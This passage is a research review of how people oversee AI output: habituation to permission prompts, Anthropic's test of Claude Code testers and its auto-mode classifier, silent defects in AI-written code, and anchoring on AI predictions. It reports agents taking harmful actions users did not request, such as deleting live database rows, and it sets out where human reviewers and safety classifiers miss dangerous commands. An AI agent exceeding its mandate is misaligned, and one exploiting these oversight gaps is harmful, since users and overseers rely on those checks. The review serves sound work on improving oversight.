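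*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a design that could separate the two. Its researchers tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on financial figures that another AI had drafted. They told the reviewer how common errors were, that looking up a figure took three minutes, and that a missed error would waste ten hours. Given those times, checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewer checked more as errors became more common, but not in the pattern that the researchers' model predicted. The result isn't direct evidence about people, but an experimenter could give human reviewers the same information and see whether they check less than the error rate and times justify.

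### From autopilots to AI assistants

Unlike pilots, chatbot users can check at their own pace, which could make them less complacent. But most users are busy with another task, and the flight-simulator participants did worst when they were also doing something else.

The best controlled evidence that people respond to an AI tool's error record comes from *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Depending on the group, the tool got one, three or five of the ten wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents among those who had seen one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce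 bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

People used the tool less after seeing more errors, but the change was small. If participants had expected the tool to do as well for them as in the demonstration, and had cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents as the error rate rose, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids dropped by 6 cents. Part of the gap may be reasonable, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted that they could.

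This experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not whether people checked its work. Someone who uses an assistant constantly may still check everything it produces. Participants also saw a summary of the tool's errors before they bid, which ordinary users do not get. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that the research it reviews does not directly test whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use. Checking may instead be a routine that people follow whether or not they trust the answer.

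The lowest error rate in the experiment was 10%, whereas the leading assistants make a major error in only a few per cent of responses. No published experiment appears to have set the error rate of a generative AI system at 1% or below and measured how many errors users caught. Sibley and colleagues used nearly perfect search feeds, which come closer to matching how rare AI errors are, but their participants watched a display for 40 minutes rather than reading answers they had asked for.

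Such an experiment would be large but possible. Researchers would need nearly 400 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 50% from one of 40%. If every participant read 100 answers with one error among them, each group would need nearly 400 people. Automation can be far more reliable than that, and in aviation some failures are too rare to reproduce in a laboratory. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* refers to systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of failure.

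### Months of use

Complacency should grow with experience, but researchers usually measure reliance on AI immediately after people try it, according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). One exception is a field study by Kahr and colleagues, in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time despite recognising its flaws.

A few studies have followed users for weeks or longer, with mixed results. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people discussed possible misinformation with an AI system over a month. Their agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. Their questioning of it rose from 12.8% to 17.7% by the second week, then fell to 15.6% by the fourth, still above its starting level. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a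 three-wave survey in which use of AI for difficult problems rose from 50% to 74%, while confidence in verifying the answers fell from 86% to 68%. The samples were small and the answers self-reported, but complacency alone would not obviously reduce people's confidence in their own checking.

Experienced users may also change how they supervise. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, interrupt it in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users more often let it act without asking permission. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when needed. These figures don't measure whether experienced users catch more errors that way.

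The most detailed long-term evidence comes from programmers who review code written by AI agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub between January and July 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

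Several checks suggest that reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall or received easier work. The typical proposed change stayed about the same size. In the same repositories, approval of AI-written code rose from 31% in January to 42% in July, while approval of human-written code fell from 38% to 29% by June. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. Yu and colleagues conclude that the pattern fits habituation better than well-founded trust, because reviewers who had checked as carefully as before would not have commented less.

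That last step is weak because a reviewer who reads every line but finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments and approve more changes. There may have been fewer faults to find, since the companies behind the agents updated them during those months and reviewers may have learned which tasks to give them. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up on the same data, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found no steady decline in how varied, technically specific or constructive the comments were, and their average length stayed at about 17.5 words. When reviewers did comment, they appear to have done so as carefully as before.

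Neither analysis measured code quality. If 10% of the early changes and 5% of the late ones were seriously faulty, a rise in approvals of about seven percentage points could be mostly justified. If the share of faulty changes stayed the same, many of the extra approvals were probably mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to trace the approved changes and count the faults found later.

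## Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time

It is easier to judge how well people check an agent's individual actions than how well they review its code, because a researcher can show someone an obviously harmful action and see whether they refuse it.

Programming agents such as Claude Code run commands on the user's computer, and these can delete files, install software or send data elsewhere. Until August 2026, Claude Code stopped before such actions by default and displayed a permission prompt, a message that shows the command and asks the user to approve or reject it.

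An approval prompt removes several of the usual reasons for missing an error. The user can't forget to check, because the agent waits for her answer. If she understands the command, she can see the danger on the screen without looking anything up. A programmer who approves a command to erase her whole project probably didn't read it, or didn't think about what she read.

Some prompts don't make the danger clear, though. Most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A command such as "python3 setup.py", an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. That paper analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the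 agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear. Even an attentive user might have approved the actions in those 31, so a fair test of attention needs a command that is plainly dangerous.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this kind. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command could not run, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

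Anthropic also gave the commands to "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

These testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the classifier alone. But people might do better if they saw only a few prompts.

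The classifier also seems to raise few false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones by the company's employees. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes may not want it to overwrite the project's history. An attentive user has an advantage in such cases because she knows what she meant by the request.

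Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for "careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and it still advises users to review major changes to live systems themselves. The experiment compares the classifier with people as they usually behave, so it provides little evidence of how the classifier compares with someone who reads every command.

### What the experiment leaves open

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance did not change with session length.

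Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people. If Anthropic chose the timing at random, testers who saw the command early should have been similar to those who saw it late, but the company says only that it came "partway through each session". If it came after a fixed number of minutes, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the fastest clickers, who might have approved the command even at the start. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in each group.

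Even if the decline is real, the experiment cannot separate its possible causes. Late in a session, testers had been working longer, had more practice at clicking "approve" and had seen more evidence that dangerous commands were rare.

The decline also explains only a small part of the failure. Most testers approved a dangerous command before a long session could have tired them. If all the testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and approved the other 874.

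One possible reason is that they worked in an environment built for the study, with nothing of their own at risk, so some may have approved commands that they would have refused on their own computers. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, even though they didn't know which behaviour mattered. The 13.6% may therefore be too low for developers working on their own projects, but it is hard to say by how much.

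Some testers may not have understood the command. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in a chart caption. It does not list the commands or say how many safe ones the testers refused. Without that false-alarm rate, we can't calculate how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. We also can't tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or approved almost everything.

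Anthropic published the results in an announcement that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. It also built the classifier to block irreversible and destructive actions, so a test of such commands would favor the classifier. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not keep them safe, but noted that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands.

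Data from real use support the experiment's result, though less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would be lower even if it prevented no harm.

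### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company reported 93% earlier in 2026 and has not explained the difference. Users approve only 61% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. Anthropic takes the lower rate for plans as a sign that users approve many permission prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention, because most requests are safe. Suppose 5 in 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 99.5%, which is more than the average Claude Code user approves. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 requests, which might include all five dangerous ones or none.

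The lower approval rate for plans doesn't settle the question either. Users may find more to object to in a plan than in a single command, since a plan may misread the task or choose a clumsy method, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes. Still, the difference shows that users don't approve everything Claude Code presents.

Many users have chosen to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. About 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. As evidence that users find the prompts a burden, these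 choices are stronger than the 97% figure, but they may also reflect a reasonable judgement that most commands are safe.

Anthropic writes that developers face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day. A developer who spent 20 seconds on each of 200 prompts would spend 67 minutes a day reading them. If only one command in several thousand would do harm, and she could undo most of the damage, she might sensibly decide to skim.

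Most prompts are safe to approve, so approvals alone don't show how closely developers read them, but researchers can ask them directly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services, so developers seem to look somewhat harder at riskier requests.

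Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving an agent's actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who did not (43%), and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

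In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), software practitioners said that how closely they checked an action depended on time pressure and trust as well as on the action's consequences. The researchers warn designers that repeated approval may come from fatigue and should not be treated as a lasting preference.

Microsoft faced the same problem with Windows Vista, released in 2007, which asked for approval before programs made major changes to a computer. Fathi, in *User Account Control*, reported in 2008 that home users approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after an update that made them less frequent. Microsoft feared that people were approving out of habit. A laboratory study gave better evidence of this, as only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt. With redesigned prompts, 83% could, so unclear wording was probably part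 of the problem.

### Habituation to security warnings

People respond less to something the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Unlike the vigilance decrement, habituation depends on repetition and can build up over weeks, even when each session is short.

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning. This could help explain why Anthropic's testers did badly even early in a session, although a weaker response may just mean that the brain recognises a familiar image more easily.

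The best evidence about behaviour comes from *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), a three-week experiment by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues. Each weekday, 102 students visited an online app store that the researchers had secretly built and chose three phone apps to install and rank. The researchers told them to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos or charge their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on these permissions, and the researchers warned them that they could lose course credit if they recommended too many dangerous apps.

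Students rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% by the end. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and over a third of the warnings were for risky apps, so neither long sessions nor the rarity of risky apps can explain the decline.

The rejection rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings the researchers varied in colour, layout or animation. None of the apps did any harm, so the students may have noticed the risky requests and stopped worrying. But both groups had the same chance to learn that the apps were harmless, so at least part of the difference between them probably came from attention.

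The students began at 87%, far above the 17% for Anthropic's testers early in a session. The students knew exactly what to look for and saw it often, while the testers had no warning that a dangerous command was coming. Habituation may explain why people get worse, but not why most of the testers failed so early.

*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) describes an older experiment that is closer to Anthropic's. People answered the same on-screen message repeatedly, and then its text changed. Vance and colleagues report that the share of people who noticed the change at once fell by about two thirds when the message had appeared more often. In a similar experiment in 2013, only 14% noticed at once. That is almost the same as Anthropic's 13.6%, but the match is probably a coincidence, because noticing new words is a different task from refusing a dangerous command.

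### When unwanted actions are common

People refuse many more unwanted actions when such actions are common and the prompts describe them in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

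The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions, but approved 94% of the actions that the task required. Most approved one unrequested action, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, perhaps because it seemed helpful. They refused 68% of the rest.

This is four or five times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary words. Seven of the 18 prompts were also for unrequested actions, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The low-prevalence effect would predict a difference in this direction. Yan's participants also spent only about two and a half minutes on the prompts, so they had little time to form a habit of approving them.

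Removing safe prompts did not make people more careful. For another group of 44 participants, an AI model automatically approved eight harmless actions, leaving ten prompts, seven of which were for unrequested actions. These participants refused 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than people who saw every prompt. Unrequested actions were already common before screening, so screening might still help more when harmful prompts are rare, for example if it raised their share from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

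A third group of 35 set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Choosing "ask" only postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and participants approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were prompted about. Overall, the rules and prompts blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, about 20 percentage points less than when people had to approve each action. This group felt about as much in control as the other two, so users' sense of control is a poor guide to how often they catch such actions.

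### Letting the agent run and stepping in

Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do, although they approve fewer of its actions individually. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. This share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Anthropic sees the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still actively monitoring the agent. The figures suggest that many are still paying attention, but they may not be supervising more than before. Users who have turned off approval prompts can't refuse a bad action at the prompt and have to interrupt the agent instead, so some of the interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

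Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, 65% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

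This approach, called supervising by exception, suits mistakes that develop slowly. A programmer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it after a minute and discard the changes. She can also run the code to see whether it works, which she couldn't do with a legal argument. But a command that deletes a database may finish before she has read it. She also has to notice the problem without being prompted, which makes her job more like watching Mackworth's clock.

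A compromise is to let the agent run freely but have it ask before doing anything irreversible. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only about these would interrupt its user about once every 125 actions. The user would have time to read each request properly, though most would still be for emails they wanted to send.

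## Errors that users read and still accept

A user can read an agent's request or a chatbot's answer in full and still accept a mistake in it. Approving a dangerous command unread is a different problem, a failure to look. In a failure to recognise, the user reads the output but doesn't see that it is wrong. In a failure to correct, she sees the error but it remains, perhaps because she doubts her own judgement or her fix doesn't work.

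These three failures are hard to tell apart from the outside, because the user accepts a wrong answer in each case. But a reminder to check will help only someone who would otherwise not have looked. Few experiments separate the three. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people use AI advice. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the advice, but only six examined whether people checked it, and only two whether they suspected it.

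### Silent defects in AI-written code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people did before they accepted faulty work, so it can show where their checks went wrong. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python programming tasks with an AI agent. The researchers decided the agent's first solution in advance. On two tasks, the code was correct. On another two, it had a silent defect, which means it broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic tests supplied with the task. On the remaining two, it failed those tests, and a comment explained the problem.

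Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each solution had to pass the tests before they could hand it in, but the instructions stated that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the solution met every requirement.

Participants readily identified the visible failures. They resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results, or 39%.

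Two thirds of the tasks in this experiment began with faulty code, and a third had a silent defect, so the result doesn't show how well people catch errors when errors are rare. The low-prevalence effect suggests people would do worse. On the other hand, participants had little to lose. One said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if the task were serious.

One task shows what it takes to catch a silent defect. Participants needed a program that calculated what each member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds too. If a member had an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the program would give a total of $40 instead of $0.

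A participant who reran the example in the instructions would have seen a correct total. So would one who tried an approved charge with a cancelled one, which is a sensible test of a real requirement. More tests like these would not have revealed the defect, because none of them included a refund. To find it, a participant had to try a refund or read the code that handled refunds. She then had to realise that $40 was wrong, change the code to subtract refunds, and run it again.

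Nine of the 12 people who faced this defect resolved it. Only one of 12 resolved the hardest defect, which was in a program that merged overlapping classes in a room's timetable. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", a difference of one character, so it also merged classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Success on the other four defects ranged from 25% to 50%. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

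### Where the checks broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced each of the 71 cases through the participant's messages, tests and edits. The table shows how each one ended.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
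| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Found the defect with a well-aimed check and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed the defect after reading the code | 2 |

Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases (92%). They noticed the defect in 32 of those 65 (49%) and fixed 28 of the 32 (88%). They failed to notice defects far more often than they failed to check or to fix what they noticed. If they had also done their own checking in the other six cases, and had succeeded as often as in the 65, they would have fixed about 31 defects instead of 28, raising the catch rate from 39% to 43%.

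In 28 of the 33 cases in which participants checked but noticed nothing, their check could not have revealed the defect. Two participants who were both paying attention got different results because they checked different things. One ran the supplied tests along with some test cases, saw everything pass and assumed that the solution was correct. The other noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, tried it, and found the defect.

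After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants resolved then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They checked about as often in the second round as in the first (91% of cases, compared with 92%), but they interpreted the results better. They recognised the defect in 11 of the 15 cases where they produced evidence of it in the first round, and in 19 of 20 in the second.

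This improvement is encouraging, but the experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so participants may have improved partly because they had practised on three similar tasks. Ordinary users also rarely get such feedback.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These percentages are rough because only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the share of defects participants resolved.

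Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Those who found a defect also had to repair it and test the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have prevented the failures. In the successful cases, participants spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), and may have been reading and thinking.

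An obvious error may also make people more careful for a while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. In an earlier interview, a user described the same effect, saying that an AI system's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". But the 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Across all the tasks, participants resolved about two in five silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come first.

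### Judging a statement in plain view

Many of these participants failed because they didn't know where to look, but people do little better when shown the exact line that may be wrong. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short Python functions, each with an assertion written by an AI model. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should always be true, in this case of the function's result. Each programmer judged the correctness of ten assertions, about half of which were wrong, and spent a little over two minutes on each.

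The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. A hit rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26% give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3. The programmers were somewhat reluctant to call an assertion wrong, but their low sensitivity was the bigger problem. With the same sensitivity and no reluctance, they would have caught 62% of the errors but also rejected 38% of the correct assertions.

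Rarity can't explain these misses, because about half the assertions were wrong. The programmers also had plenty of time and could see the relevant line. Encouraging them to be more suspicious would mostly have made them reject more correct assertions.

One function returned the items that two lists had in common. The AI's incorrect assertion worked for most lists but failed if the first list contained a shared item twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it recognised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it. Trying the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] would have exposed the mistake, but a programmer had to think of including a duplicate.

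The researchers then asked ten more programmers to think aloud as they judged five assertions each. The programmers tended to do well when they could match each part of an assertion with a part of the function's description, but they did badly when they relied on intuition. They made 11 wrong judgements in total, and seven of these were among the 12 judgements that involved intuition.

Neither general programming experience nor experience writing assertions predicted accuracy. This conflicts with Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where skilled programmers had an advantage and could run tests and rewrite the code. Skill may help people more in devising a test than in judging a line by eye, but the samples are too small to be sure.

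### Wrong predictions about patients

The programmers may have been unable to judge the assertions. In Morey and colleagues' experiment on intensive-care patients, people misjudged cases that they could have judged well on their own.

According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), nursing students and nurses each reviewed ten cases on a screen showing the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and personal details. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and the researchers scored them on whether they gave higher ratings to the patients who turned out to have emergencies.

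When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. For example, if participants rated emergencies 3 points higher than other patients without AI, a 100% drop would mean that they rated both groups the same, and a 120% drop would mean that they were slightly more worried about the patients who were safe.

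Participants without AI easily handled some of the cases that the AI got most wrong. The information that contradicted the prediction was on the same screen, and in some conditions the AI's notes drew attention to it, but the notes made little difference. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

Morey and colleagues argue that the AI's prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and that participants were not being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. Further analysis suggested that participants could not reliably tell when the prediction was wrong. Their explanation is plausible, but ratings of concern can't show what someone was thinking. Nearly all the participants were students, and a dozen licensed nurses are too few to establish how experienced staff would do.

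People do not always defer to a machine in this way. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A radiologist who discounts the AI is less likely to follow it into an error, but also loses the benefit when it is right. Neither the radiologists nor the users who deferred were good at deciding when to believe the machine.

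### Errors that are easy to see

Teachers left much of an error uncorrected even when the evidence against it was very clear. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to mark one piece of student work in their own subject. Each teacher also saw a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI grading system.

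The mark was always wrong. A list beside the student's answer labelled each of its five parts as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could find the fair mark by counting. The student deserved 8 in the harsh version, where four parts were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was.

Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair one.

| Proposed mark of 5 | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to AI |
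|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 points away | 1.6 points away |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 points away | 1.8 points away |

In the harsh version, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). That is 22% of the gap for a colleague's mark, the figure the researchers emphasise. The unadjusted difference between the averages was 0.2 points, or about 14%. In the lenient version, the label made no reliable difference.

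The AI label therefore had a small effect compared with the error that teachers left uncorrected regardless of the label. The proposed mark of 5 was 3 points too low, and final marks were still about 1.5 points from the fair mark on average. Many teachers may have chosen a mark about halfway between the proposed and fair marks, but the average would also be 1.5 if half of them had corrected the mark completely and the other half had left it at 5.

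It is also unclear from the experiment how many teachers noticed the mistake. Some may have skimmed the list, since the only reward for completing the survey was a donation of half a euro to charity. Others may have seen that four parts were correct and decided that the work was still not worth an 8. Several wrote that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account when they mark. That could explain some of the generous marks for weak work, but it is a poor reason to leave a good student with a harsh mark.

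Teachers rated the AI grader as less able, less fair and less responsible than a colleague, yet they deferred to it more when it graded too harshly. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant" (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI seem competent. In their statistical analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability and responsibility account for much of the effect. But teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying that choice. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even in the harsh version. The finding that teachers deferred more is therefore better established than this explanation for it.

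The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology. But the differences between groups were too uncertain to show that technical confidence makes people worse overseers.

### Is fluent wording to blame?

Polished wording may be one reason users accept errors they have read. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites research in which the length and style of an answer affected users' confidence in it, regardless of its quality.

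Kaufman and colleagues tested the effect of adding plain-English comments to some of the assertions. Vague comments, which left out one of an assertion's conditions, raised programmers' average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 compared with no comment. But programmers judged 54% of these assertions correctly, compared with 63% of those without a comment, though this drop may be due to chance. Even exact comments did not reliably improve accuracy. Explanations can evidently make people feel that they understand something better than they do.

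In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 high-school graduates eight answers each to problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants were unlikely to be able to solve the problems themselves, and half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answers, while others also saw explanations of various types.

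Participants who saw an explanation arguing that the answer was right accepted more answers, both correct and wrong, than those who saw the answer alone. They accepted 75% of the correct answers, compared with 61%, and about 58% of the wrong ones, compared with 53%. Those who saw arguments for and against accepted 47% of the wrong answers. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

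These experiments suggest that wording plays a modest role, but persuasive prose can't fully explain why users accept errors. The nurses and students who misjudged patients were looking at a bar and a percentage. The Greek teachers moved their own marks toward the mark of 5 they were shown, whether it came from a colleague or from AI.

A more likely common cause is anchoring, in which people start from the answer in front of them and adjust it too little. This would explain why a bare number can mislead as badly as a well-written paragraph. It would explain why Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight only if they had anchored on their own reading of the image. People may favor whichever answer they consider first, and chatbot users usually see the machine's answer before forming their own.

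### Confidence is a poor guide to missed errors

Users often decide whether to recheck something by how sure they feel. Confidence would have been a poor guide in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where participants rated how confident they were that each solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 to 34 of the 43 solutions (79%) in which a silent defect remained. If they had rechecked only the solutions they rated 3 or lower, they would have revisited nine of those 43.

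Average confidence was almost the same for defects that participants resolved and those they missed (4.30 and 4.12 in the first round, 4.22 and 3.94 in the second). Confidence barely changed after participants saw their first-round results, although many had just learned that they had handed in faulty code. It also varied little between tasks, averaging 4.08 on the timetable task, where one person in 12 succeeded, and 3.83 on a task where half did. Kaufman and colleagues found the same pattern, with average confidence close to 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion was right or whether the programmer judged it correctly.

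These figures show that confidence is uninformative about whether participants caught a defect, but not that overconfidence caused the misses. Participants were slightly less confident about the defects they overlooked, and they should have been more confident about them if overconfidence were the main reason they overlooked some defects and not others. They also rated their confidence after they had finished checking. People stop checking when they are satisfied, so high confidence at the end may only mean that their tests had passed. That confidence does help explain why they saw no reason to continue.

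People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. They averaged 4.14 out of 5 on the silent defects people resolved and 3.49 on those they missed. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point higher on the one they resolved. Finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough, which would exaggerate the difference. The ratings were also useful only for comparing one person's tasks, since people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not spend more time checking than others. Asking "Did I check this less carefully than usual?" might still help a user more than asking "Am I sure?"

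### What more attention could achieve

Whether more care would help users catch an error depends on what they need to recognize it. Anyone can spot some errors by comparing the answer with the question or with a document they already have. Catching others requires a source the user doesn't have at hand, or knowledge the user can't pick up in a few minutes.

| What the user needs | Examples of errors |
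|---|---|
| Care | A total that doesn't add up, a paragraph that contradicts the one before it, a summary that misstates a document she has open |
| An outside source | An invented citation, an outdated price, the wrong date for a real event |
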